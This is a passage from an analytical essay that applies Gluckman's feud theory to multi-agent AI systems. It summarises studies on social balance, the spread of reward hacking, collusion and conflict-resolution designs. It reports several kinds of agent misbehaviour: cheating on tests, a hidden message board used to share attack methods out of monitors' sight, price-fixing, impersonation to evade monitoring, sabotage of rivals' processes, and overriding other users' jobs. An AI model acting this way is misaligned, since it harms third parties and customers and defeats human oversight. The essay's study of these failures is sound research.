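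The experiment had six versions. The instructions called a tie a "relationship", an "appraisal" or an "opinion", and each wording had a "homophily" version and an "influence" version. In the homophily versions, an agent compared its own view of the third agent with its partner's. In the influence versions, an agent considered how another agent regarded it. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in balance. Mistral, the smallest model, refused to answer in one version.

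| Version | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship, homophily | 76.6 | 5.6 | – |
| Relationship, influence | 87.5 | 25.6 | 9.4 |
| Appraisal, homophily | 100 | 44.2 | 23.4 |
| Appraisal, influence | 54.7 | 0 | 7.8 |
| Opinion, homophily | 18.8 | 98.4 | 10.9 |
| Opinion, influence | 26.9 | 56.3 | 7.8 |

Under homophily, replacing "appraisal" with "opinion" cut the larger Llama model's share from 100 to 19 per cent and raised the smaller one's from 44 to 98 per cent. A near-synonym should not have made so much difference if divided loyalties consistently pushed the models to resolve them.

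Like Davis, Cisneros-Velarde counted three mutual enemies as balanced, but a triad qualified only if both members of each pair agreed about their tie. Five of the 64 possible sign patterns are balanced by this definition, so random answers would produce balance 7.8 per cent of the time. Llama 3 70B did far better, averaging 60.7 per cent over the six versions. That average would be no better than chance if every tie were mutual, because five of the eight possible patterns would then be balanced, or 62.5 per cent. Mistral twice scored exactly 7.8 per cent, which was also the share of triads that were balanced at the start.

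Coin-tossing is a generous comparison, however, because a model may simply prefer to be friendly. One that always answered "positive" would produce a balanced triad every time without considering anyone else's ties. If each answer were positive with probability *q*, whatever the other ties were, the chance of balance would be

*q*⁶ + 3*q*²(1 − *q*)⁴ + (1 − *q*)⁶

The three terms represent three friends, two friends with a common enemy, and three enemies. At *q* = 0.92 the total is about 61 per cent, the same as Llama 3 70B's average. Most of the balanced triads that the Llama models produced consisted of three friends. Politeness could therefore explain much of the result, but probably not all of it, because Llama 3 70B produced a variety of balanced patterns in one version.

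Some agents did reason as the theory predicts. One Llama 3 70B agent had divided loyalties and took a side, turning against a friend because "someone I liked (Individual 1) dislikes someone I also like (Individual 2)".

If all three agents followed the theory at once, the one in the middle would lose both its friends. Suppose the payroll company's agent is friendly with the bank's and the insurer's, which are enemies. Those two would become friends because they both like the payroll agent. In the same round, the payroll agent would turn against each of them for disliking its other friend, and each would turn against the payroll agent for liking its enemy. The triad would then be balanced, with the payroll agent as the common enemy. This happens because all the agents in the experiment change their ties simultaneously, whereas in the models of Antal and colleagues one tie changes at a time.

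Many triads stopped changing without reaching balance. Llama 3 70B's ties kept the same signs through the last five rounds in 92 per cent of runs, but only 61 per cent of runs ended in balance. So at least 31 per cent of runs settled into an unbalanced pattern. Some of these probably contained one-sided ties rather than true divided loyalties. In groups of ten, where every triad had to be balanced, the same model reached balance in only 2 of 60 runs.

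### When agents have to work out who is friend or enemy

An agent in real use would rarely receive a list of who likes whom. In *The PIMMUR Principles*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) criticised many simulations of this kind for giving the agents too much information, and reran this one with Llama 3 70B. They gave each of the three agents a name and a personality. The agents talked as a group and in pairs, and each had to infer from the conversation how the other two got on. Each agent then described its opinions in ordinary language, and a program classified each description as positive or negative.

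In the September 2026 version of the paper, 34.4 per cent of 640 runs ended in balance, compared with 60.7 per cent under the original design. The first figure was 10.9 per cent in the 2025 version, so the size of the fall is uncertain. An agent that was friendly with two agents who were enemies of each other usually kept both friendships.

The 60.7 per cent figure may also not be the right one to compare with. It matches the average of Cisneros-Velarde's six versions, but the rerun asked agents for opinions under homophily, and the original figure for that version was only 18.8 per cent. Compared with that figure, balance became more common when agents had to infer the ties. Zhou and colleagues also did not explain how they scored a pair in which only one agent liked the other. The 34.4 per cent figure is more than four times the rate random answers would give if they counted such a pair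 as unbalanced, but little more than half the random rate if they somehow treated every tie as mutual.

The fall could also have happened because the agents were slightly less friendly. In the formula above, reducing *q* from 0.92 to 0.84 lowers the share of balanced triads from about 61 to 35 per cent, even though the agents ignore each other's ties in both cases. The program that classified the opinions may also have made errors. An agent may describe an enemy politely, and a program that looks for pleasant words could classify this as friendship.

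Zhou and colleagues introduced their changes in stages, a method called ablation, which helps because the changes suggest different explanations. If hiding the ties reduces balance, the agents may have left conflicts unresolved because they didn't notice that their friends were each other's enemies. If personalities reduce balance, some agents may be more willing than others to put up with divided loyalties. Only the second result would suggest that an agent knows its friends are enemies and is content to keep both.

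The models in the original experiment may also have recognised the theory and given the answers it called for. The original question presented the three ties in consecutive sentences, like a logic puzzle. When Zhou and colleagues gave these instructions to several models and asked what the experiment was studying, all of them identified it. But those models were newer than Llama 3 70B, and a model that can name a theory when asked may not use it unprompted. Cisneros-Velarde had searched Llama 3 70B's explanations for signs of the theory and found "social balance" in 3 out of 230,400. "Dissonance", psychologists' term for the discomfort of inconsistent attitudes, was more common, but it appeared in at most 14 per cent of explanations in any version. The model may have learned the theory's rules from its training text without naming them, so recognition remains a plausible explanation for part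 of the result.

Agents may keep both friendships, which is mildly encouraging for Gluckman's argument. The payroll company's agent can carry an offer between the bank's agent and the insurer's only if it is still on speaking terms with both. But Gluckman's peacemakers acted because the quarrel was harming them, and the agents in these experiments had no data, server, food supply or anything else to lose if their friends fought. An agent untroubled by divided loyalties may be like the men of lineage K in Sakaltutan, who sat in both enemies' guest rooms but did not bring about a peace. Both experiments recorded only how agents regarded each other, and neither shows that an agent with two friends at odds will try to reconcile them.

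### What else passes between connected agents

A tie also lets agents see what others do and copy it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this with programming problems that nobody could solve honestly, because one of the tests required a wrong answer. The instructions told agents to report a task they could not complete, and forbade them to write code that merely produced the expected answer. Writing such code is an example of reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass the check.

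Copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7 per cent of the time when they worked alone. When they worked in teams and could read each other's earlier work, 94 per cent of those who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled what the record contained. Adding a single accepted cheat raised cheating from 44 to 96 per cent for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9 to 86 per cent for the older GPT-4.1.

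To see how far cheating could spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. Vaid told one agent in each network to cheat in every round and 64 to submit honest code. Among the rest, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those without one. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters on the first of two problems rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds.

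Copying can't explain most of the first cheats, because 11 per cent of the 191 ordinary agents in a network is about 21, and the original cheater had only six neighbours. Seeing honest work fail may have caused some of them, since 14 per cent of agents in a separate experiment cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test. No agent cheated on the second problem, although those networks also had a planted cheater. The gap between 44 and 2 per cent probably reflects the problem as well as the neighbours, because an agent facing a tempting problem is more likely both to cheat and to have neighbours who cheat. The experiments that changed only the record are better evidence of copying.

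The shape of the network may also matter. In half the networks, an agent's neighbours were mostly neighbours of each other. In the others, Vaid reshuffled the links so that they reached across the whole network. Cheating spread to 34 per cent of agents in the reshuffled networks and 26 per cent in the clustered ones. The experiment was too small to establish a difference, but one would make sense, because links between distant groups, like the marriages Gluckman valued, may also spread bad habits fastest.

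The same links can also spread warnings. When the honest agents in the networks announced that the test was faulty, cheating stayed at 12 per cent after three rounds instead of reaching 30. In teams, a warning worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. When the record labelled the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent of agents still cheated despite the warning, compared with 20 per cent when it did not. Rejecting cheats only partly solved the problem. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the agents who then saw one also cheated.

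Models also differ. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid notes that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did in another team's experiment, so this resistance may depend on the version or the task.

Agents can be exposed to each other's cheating without direct contact. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical proofs. The system automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library. After one agent found a way to get false proofs accepted, others that searched the library for good techniques found its cheats.

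None of these agents was retaliating, and their links to neighbours were not cross-cutting ties in Gluckman's sense, because an agent lost nothing if it stopped seeing a neighbour's code. But retaliation might spread in the same way. If the insurer's agent deletes the bank's changes and the code site accepts the deletion, another agent with a grievance might read the record and try the same thing. It would do so without being asked to show solidarity or threatened for refusing, the two pressures that recruit relatives to a feud.

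### Cooperation against outsiders

In a case OpenAI researchers described in August 2026, agents did use their links to harm someone else. During cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Anderson, they set up a hidden message board using file names in an internal system they had compromised, shared attack methods on it, and began calling themselves a "swarm". One agent gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue. OpenAI cleared the board without realising what it was, and the agents later set it up again.

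Anderson is cautious about how much the agents influenced each other. An agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the other agents' behavior may mainly have given it an excuse. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for these tests and was using models that refused fewer hacking requests. Still, some agents may have used the shared methods to do what they could not have done alone. OpenAI believes the agents deferred to each other partly because they had been trained to work under another agent's direction.

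These agents got on well with one another, so counting only the conflicts between them would make the group look peaceful and miss the harm it did to Hugging Face.

Anthropic found a milder version of this in a pricing game. Three to eight agents each bought the same product for 10 and resold it, trying to maximise their own profit. The game was based on an economic model in which customers buy from the cheapest seller, so rivals undercut each other until the price is close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One told the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin".

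A price war is a cycle of retaliation, and the agents' argument for avoiding one was sound from their point of view. If three sellers together serve 90 customers a day and charge 15 instead of 11, they avoid a damaging fight, but their customers pay 360 more a day in total.

Taking away the private channel did not stop the agents. They could still see each other's prices on a public listings board, and they matched them to the penny. In theory, keeping prices high should be harder with more sellers, because each gets a smaller share of the profit and gains more by undercutting. By the calculation in Thomas's example, a dollar next period must be worth at least 50 cents today for two sellers to keep prices high, about 67 cents for three and 87.5 cents for eight.

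The agents may also have needed less of a relationship than people would, because copies of one model often make the same choice independently. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate versions of the code identical names. Sellers that reason alike may arrive at the same high price without promising each other anything, so they may not compete even if they have no friendly ties.

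Removing ties may also make agents worse at cooperating when cooperation would benefit everyone. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models write strategies for games such as sharing a limited resource. Some strategies were meant to favour the group and others the individual player. Players were anonymous, could not communicate, and saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. When simulated users could copy whoever was earning more, selfish strategies came to dominate the larger groups, and everybody earned little. The study did not include games with ties, so we can't tell whether ties would have helped, but a player who knew its neighbours could at least have rewarded those who showed restraint.

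Developers who train agents competitively risk making them aggressive, but Anderson warns that cooperative training may make them too ready to follow a group. Friendly ties between the sellers' agents would probably make price wars rarer but price-fixing easier, because both depend on whether the sellers trust each other.

Ties to the people who would pay for the agreement could instead discourage it. A Nuer husband restrained his brothers because their victims would have been his own in-laws. No seller in the pricing game had a comparable tie to the customers. If one seller's agent had also bought supplies for some of the customers, it would have had a reason to object, because the higher price would have cost its own principals money.

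## Whether Gluckman's conditions hold for deployed AI agents

Gluckman's argument seems to need more than valued ties to the other side. The Nuer met all six of its conditions without anyone designing them. AI agents mostly don't meet them, so somebody would have to supply substitutes.

The table lists some candidates. "Tested" means researchers tried the candidate on AI agents and measured the result, although none of the tests involved retaliation. "Proposed" means a published work recommends it for agents. "Speculative" means it follows from reasoning about feuds or games and has little other support.

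| Condition | What supplied it among the Nuer | Possible substitute for agents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Close agnates whom everybody knew | Verified identifiers that lead to an answerable owner | Proposed |
| Overlap | Marriage outside the clan, moving house | Third parties that run different models | Speculative |
| Stakes | Cattle, uncles, shared food | Reputation records | Proposed |
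| Stakes | Cattle, uncles, shared food | Lasting memory, deposits | Speculative |
| Influence | Relatives' right to speak | A lead whom every owner tells its agent to follow | Tested |
| Settlement | The leopard-skin chief, bloodwealth | An order of priority that every agent knows | Tested |
| Settlement | The leopard-skin chief, bloodwealth | Arbitrators, restoring the earlier state, calling a person | Proposed |
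| Settlement | The leopard-skin chief, bloodwealth | Compensation | Speculative |
| Time | The chief's homestead | Blocking an action until the agent has read its messages | Tested |
| Time | The chief's homestead | Enforced delays, rate limits | Proposed |

### Liability

A Nuer killer could not change his agnates. An AI agent's identity is much less stable, because its owner can copy it, rename it or give it a different job within minutes.

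Agents can also pass themselves off as each other. In Anthropic's experiment with conflicting instructions, an Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust program report that it was the TypeScript one, so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring software would leave it alone. Some agents planted malicious code that looked like another agent's work, so anyone who retaliated on that evidence would have punished the wrong party. According to Anderson, copies of Mythos 5 in a UK AI Security Institute test used GitHub accounts that other agents had created, so an account name did not show which agent had acted.

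Even a correctly identified agent may have been following a stranger's orders. In February 2026, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents that had email accounts, lasting memory and control of their own computers. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues report in *Agents of Chaos* that some agents obeyed people who did not own them, and that people could deceive agents by faking an identity.

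It makes most sense to hold the owner liable. The copies of a model would be a poor vengeance group, because they work for people who have never heard of each other and can't control each other's agents. If the payroll company's agent runs on the same model as the bank's, punishing the payroll company for the lost code would be pointless and unfair. But the bank can change its agent's instructions, limit what it may delete or switch it off, and renaming the agent doesn't change who owns it.

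*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, proposes linking each agent to a principal whose identity any other party can check. Each organisation would also sign a record of what its agents did with a cryptographic mark that only it can produce. A signature doesn't prove that the record is true, but it stops the organisation from changing its account later. Parts of such a system are already in use for payments. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and both banks see that an agent, not the cardholder, made a purchase.

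This can work among organisations that accept common rules. On the open internet, as Reid and colleagues point out, nobody has the authority to require identifiers. Reliable identifiers could also make retaliation worse if they were introduced before the other conditions were met, because an angry owner would have a precise target but no way to settle the dispute.

### Overlap

The Nuer ban on marrying within the clan gave people ties to other groups. AI agents have no comparable rule, so their ties depend on their owners' business. If a company bought everything from one supplier, its agent would have no ties elsewhere.

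Agents may also share an owner, a tool or a model. A shared owner is a strong reason for restraint, since the owner suffers if one of its agents harms another. A shared tool gives both users a reason to keep it working. A shared model makes two agents similar but gives them neither of these reasons, because they lose nothing by breaking with each other. If the bank's agent blocks a copy of itself that works for the insurer, the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) are as useful to the bank as before.

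Anthropic describes individual agents as "low variance", and many of them gave their code identical names. In a fiction workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents each to make something impressive, more than half built one of the same two kinds of program and ran into similar failures, even though they could have talked to each other about it.

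Anthropic's agents all defected at once in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, evidently because whatever led one of them to defect also led the rest to. If some of them had been there to make peace, they might well have failed at the same moment as the agents they were supposed to restrain.

Suppose any agent has a 20 per cent chance of mistaking a routine deletion for an attack. If the insurer's agent makes this mistake, it retaliates unless at least one of three agents with ties to both sides sees the mistake and corrects it. If the four agents judge independently, they all make the mistake in only one case in 625 (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they are copies that always judge alike, they all make it in one case in five. The three peacemakers then prevent no retaliation, because they are wrong whenever the insurer's agent is.

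Real copies would fall somewhere between these extremes. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than its own did, since they will have different instructions and histories and won't all be Claude models. An agent's ties are part of its circumstances, so the payroll agent could judge differently from the insurer's even if they are copies. Similarity can also help, because an agent inclined to make peace is in less danger from a copy with the same inclination. Nearly all of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. But relying on a population of copies is risky because they share one set of habits, whereas a Nuer village had both hotheaded and cautious people in every generation.

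Reid and colleagues list a mixture of models as one protection against errors that many agents make together. Using the mixture to supply peacemakers goes beyond their proposal and is speculative. It would also be hard to arrange, because an organisation usually can't see which model another organisation's agent runs on unless their agreement requires disclosure.

The apparent overlap may also be fake. A Nuer family would have found it difficult to fake a tie by marriage, but a party deploying AI agents can pose as many parties, which is known as a Sybil attack. The insurer, for example, could register a supposedly neutral mediator that acts in its favour.

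Real overlap also has a drawback, at least where agents divide up resources by bidding for them. Janz, Camacho and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Inter-Agent Conflicts and Approaches to Conflict Resolution in Network Management*, summarise a mathematical result by Lovén and colleagues about markets in which services depend on one another. If the dependencies branch like a tree, without cross-cutting ties between stages, a market does as well as a planner who knows everything, and nobody gains by lying about what a service is worth to them. If the dependencies are tangled, prices may never stabilise. The result covers a single round of bidding, so it can't show how a long relationship would go, but it suggests that the ties that give agents a reason to settle disputes may also make it harder to find terms that suit everybody.

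### Stakes

A Nuer husband suffered personally if he fell out with his in-laws, but the payroll agent loses nothing if the insurer blocks it. The payroll company loses the use of a server, which will restrain the agent only if its training or instructions make it consider that loss. Anthropic notes that agents currently enter a market with "no reputation to lose" and "no colleague who remembers them".

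Even so, some models mostly leave other users' work alone. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave several users an agent each and made the agents share a scarce resource. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and tested up to five models in each. In one setting, the agents of 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs, and any agent could cancel another's jobs. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times a night. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times a night, and Claude Opus 5 never did.

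All the models faced the same scenarios, so the difference must come from the models themselves and not from what they stood to lose. Another AI model judged whether there had been consent, and the researchers did not check its judgements against people's. Within a given scenario, nights with such takeovers usually produced more valuable work than nights without them, so an owner who looked only at output would have no reason to discourage the takeovers.

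Lasting memory might give an agent something to lose, because it could then recall who had helped it. Christine Kozobarich observed such agents in the AI Village, a long-running project in which 27 agents now work eight hours a day. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026) explains that an agent chooses what to add to its memory file after every 40 actions and summarises the file when it gets too long. The summaries tend to keep conclusions and drop the doubts that went with them.

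That is a problem if memory is supposed to restrain retaliation. After two or three summaries, "The insurer's agent may have deleted our changes on purpose" could become "the insurer's agent attacked us", and the next session would start from that version. The Village agents also wrote long histories and lists of lessons that they rarely reread, even when they could search them. To restrain an agent, a record of past help would have to be shown to it just as it was about to retaliate. Neither Kozobarich nor Shapira and colleagues tested whether memory makes agents more careful with each other.

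A reputation record stores the memory outside the agent, where others can see it. Reid and colleagues propose such records but warn that they are useless unless identities last. Suppose an agent gains 10 by breaking an agreement and loses a reputation worth 30. If its owner can buy a new name with equally good standing for 2, the owner comes out 8 ahead. A platform can prevent this by trusting newcomers very little, but that also disadvantages honest newcomers. An agent may also behave well for months to cheat when the most is at stake, because a reputation worth 30 does not protect an agreement that someone can break for a gain of 40.

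For a quarrel between agents, the bigger problem may be that an agent can retaliate by filing a bad report. The insurer's agent, for example, could use one to lower the bank's score. Groups of agents could also raise each other's scores or gang up on an outsider. Janz and colleagues cite another result by Lovén, in which monitoring did not discourage cheating by agents that persist and learn. Only removing the incentive to cheat worked, for example through binding commitments or competition among providers.

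One kind of binding commitment is a deposit, which each owner pays in advance and loses if its agent attacks another. If an attack would bring a gain of 10 and an arbitrator would identify the attacker half the time, the deposit has to be more than 20 to deter it. Mistakes would make this expensive for honest owners, who would lose about 0.4 per dealing on average if the arbitrator wrongly blamed their agents in 2 per cent of dealings. Reid and colleagues recommend enforceable promises between agents, for instance through smart contracts, which are programs that carry out the terms of an agreement automatically, but deposits against retaliation remain speculative.

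Even a perfectly fair deposit works differently from a marriage, because it makes the would-be attacker careful but gives the payroll company nothing to gain by calming the bank and the insurer. One could instead copy collective liability by making every owner in a group forfeit money if any one of their agents attacked somebody, but some owners would then pay for attacks they could not have prevented.

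### Influence

The payroll agent has no recognised right to speak at the bank, whereas even distant Nuer relatives had one among their kin. It can plead with the bank's agent or threaten to stop dealing with it, but that agent takes its instructions from the bank.

The payroll agent's duties to its company limit it further. *CalBench* (2026) tests whether several assistants can schedule meetings without seeing each other's calendars. It draws on work that treats an assistant as a delegate who owes its user care, loyalty and confidentiality, and no assistant in the test has authority over the whole group. The payroll agent might know a fact about its company's accounts that would prove the bank's deletion was harmless, but be forbidden to reveal it. Its company also might not want it to spend time on disputes between others.

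Loyalty to both sides can make a person a peacemaker, but in an agent it can be a serious fault. Ash, one of the agents that Shapira and colleagues studied, worked for a man named Chris. Natalie, who did not own Ash, asked it to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails, so it offered to reset the whole email account, checked twice that Natalie agreed, and went ahead. It then lost access to its own mail, which it needed for its work for Chris, and never properly verified that the secret was gone. An agent that strangers can persuade this easily might respond to a plea for peace, but it might just as readily help with an attack.

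There is further evidence that agents sway each other for the worse. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single persuasive, hostile agent in a debate lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Agents with the right information may also fail to persuade the others. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two people to hire. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own that together favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while groups of the other models did so only 17 to 36 per cent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. So a third party who knows why the bank deleted the function may not mention it, or may mention it without persuading anyone.

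More potential peacemakers may not help, because agents in a group often leave problems to others. Jones (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared teams with single agents on two software projects and ten consulting proposals. Agents in teams were less likely to look for safety problems in the whole system and more likely to ignore or explain away the ones they came across. Having them criticise each other's work or talk in a group chat did not reliably fix this, but making one agent responsible for safety did, as did having a coordinator publish safety requirements.

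Paliskara and colleagues saw the same kind of withdrawal in the shared-budget setting. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent for Sonnet 5, and from 82 to 25 per cent for GPT-5.6-sol. They then gave the Claude teams a lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. In some versions only the lead could change jobs, while in others it could only advise, but each user told their agent to follow the lead's decisions. Every version beat the leaderless team at every size, by 13 to 57 per cent of the best possible score.

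The advisory lead had no kin, history or power over the other agents, only the standing that their users had given it. Owners can therefore use instructions to give an agent the kind of standing that Nuer relatives had by birth. But the bank and the insurer would have to agree on a lead before they quarrelled. Like the leopard-skin chief, that lead would be an appointed outsider, so it would have no tie of its own to lose if the two sides kept fighting.

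### Settlement

The most detailed counterpart among agents to the Nuer way of settling feuds is the paper by Janz and colleagues, dated 10 June 2026. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, and it concerns agents that run communication networks. The draft is a proposal by four individuals, not a standard.

Janz and colleagues classify conflicts by what could resolve them. Sometimes two demands can't both be met, as when one agent must keep traffic through a mobile cell below 5 megabits a second and another must keep it above 8. Somebody then has to refuse one demand, send it back to its owner or apply a rule of priority. Demands that trade off against each other, such as more capacity and lower cost, can be open to negotiation or pricing. If the result depends on which agent acts first, the remedy is to make them take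 turns. The hardest conflicts appear only once the system is running, for example when one agent tilts an antenna to improve coverage and a power-saving feature cancels the gain. An agent may also face a fixed rule that isn't negotiable.

They recommend blocking forbidden actions in advance, choosing a decision method that suits the type of conflict, and testing the decision on a simulated copy of the network. If something still goes wrong, the system returns to the last working configuration and pages a human operator.

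The bank and the insurer could use much of this. If the two agents exchanged their reasons, they might agree on a faster version of the function. The host of the code could restore the bank's lost week from a backup, whereas a dead man's family could only receive a substitute for what it had lost. Not all harm to software can be repaired this way. Reid and colleagues stress that once data or a binding order has crossed to another organisation, the sender can't recall it alone.

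The IETF draft has no counterpart to bloodwealth. Returning to the last working arrangement repairs the network, but nobody pays for an afternoon's interruption or admits fault. That may be reasonable for agents that bear no grudges. Their owners might still want compensation, and an owner who gets none may order the next retaliation. Reid and colleagues come closer by proposing that contracts name arbitrators, define what counts as evidence, and allow parties to cancel valuable agreements within a set period. They add that this works only at human speed.

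Many of Anthropic's agents called a person when they reached a truce. This works only if the person has authority over both sides. If an engineer at the bank answers, the insurer has no reason to accept the decision.

Paliskara and colleagues measured how well several arrangements worked in a setting similar to the bank's and the insurer's. Four users each wanted a correction merged into shared code before a deadline. In the hardest scenario, testing all four corrections would take 130 minutes of machine time and only 105 were available, so one user's correction had to be left out. The table shows the value of what the agents merged as a percentage of the best feasible plan's value.

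| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Four agents that can write to each other | 65 | 55 |
| The same, with a lead but no guidance | 38 | 44 |
| The same, with a written charter and no lead | 81 | 58 |
| Agents know the release manager's order of priority | 97 | 67 |
| Agents know the order and that the last item must be dropped | 83 | 95 |
| Agents know the order, and a lead announces that the last item is dropped | 95 | 96 |
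| One agent serves all four users | 79 | 79 |

A lead without guidance made things considerably worse, while a known order of priority brought large gains, sometimes even without a lead. The three arrangements that used the order had only four or five runs each in this scenario, so the differences among them may be due to chance. The single agent serving everybody did not know the order, so comparing its score with the others is slightly unfair. The results still suggest that a mediator helps little until the parties have something definite to apply. The customary number of cattle may have contributed as much to Nuer settlements as the chief who asked for them.

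The order came from a release manager whom all four users presumably accepted. The bank and the insurer have no such manager in common. A general rule against interference would be easier to agree on, but it seems to work less well. In a third setting, where users' agents shared a food order or a booking, rules against overriding others improved the Claude teams' results but did not stop the overriding.

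The closest case to compensation involved a fully booked clinic, where an urgent patient's agent had to take a routine patient's appointment, then find that patient another one and tell them. With clear instructions about when to book and what information to act on, teams of Opus 5 agents completed both parts of this task in 95.3 per cent of cases, up from 70.5 per cent, and Sonnet 5 teams did so in 91.8 per cent, up from 65.3 per cent. These agents could evidently repair harm they caused to a third party when the procedure required it, but that is very different from two hostile owners agreeing on a price.

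### Time

A Nuer killer could stay with the chief for weeks while tempers cooled, but agents can do a lot of damage in the time it takes a person to read an alert. Some of the agents in Anthropic's experiment wrote programs that repeatedly searched for a competitor's processes and stopped them, so the sabotage continued without further decisions by the agents. If such a program acts once a second and an engineer needs ten minutes to respond, it will act 600 times before the engineer responds.

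Reid and colleagues propose several kinds of delay. A platform could make agents wait between deciding on a transaction and carrying it out, or give their owners a cooling-off period before a transaction becomes final. It could limit how often each agent may act. It could install circuit breakers, which slow or stop all agents when activity passes a threshold, as stock exchanges do when prices fall too fast. Reid and colleagues advise keeping the threshold secret so that agents can't stay just below it, and admit that the threshold is hard to choose.

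With a limit of one deletion an hour, the bank's agent and the insurer's could each make at most one before the engineer arrived. The limit would have to apply to each owner, because otherwise a company with a hundred agents could make a hundred deletions an hour. It also wouldn't reduce how many further acts each act provokes. If every deletion still led to one in return, the cycle would continue more slowly until somebody used the extra time to settle the dispute.

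One tested arrangement makes agents use the time before an order to read their messages. In the setting with shared orders and bookings, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. In 94 to 99 per cent of runs, the request had been sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had it in view when ordering in only 47 to 67 per cent. Paliskara and colleagues took runs in which the Claude teams had ignored the request and repeated them with a block on ordering until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams then honoured the request in 73.1 per cent of the repeats, compared with 45.5 per cent without the block. Sonnet 5 teams honoured it in 62.3 per cent, compared with 30.3 per cent. Letting only a lead place the order brought no improvement.

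A code host could apply the same rule to retaliation. The insurer's agent would have to open the bank's note about slow payments before it could undo the bank's changes. This might prevent quarrels that begin with a misunderstanding, but it would not stop an agent from retaliating after reading the note.

Delays can also cause trouble if they affect some agents more than others. Janz and colleagues describe four programs that together enlarge one customer's share of a mobile network. The program that controls radio capacity adjusts within a fraction of a second, while the one that controls routes takes seconds or minutes. Between the two adjustments, another customer's service falls below its promised speed, even though all four programs are working correctly. If the insurer's agent had to wait an hour and the bank's did not, the insurer might reasonably see the delay as part of the attack.

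An agent that finds an intruder copying customers' records can't wait an hour to block it, so any rule about delays needs an exception for emergencies. Agents that are quick to assume hostility, as Anthropic's were, will treat many ordinary disputes as emergencies. A narrower exception would let an agent protect its own systems at once but make it wait before touching anybody else's. The insurer's agent could then close its test server immediately, but would have to leave the bank's week of changes alone until someone had read the notes.
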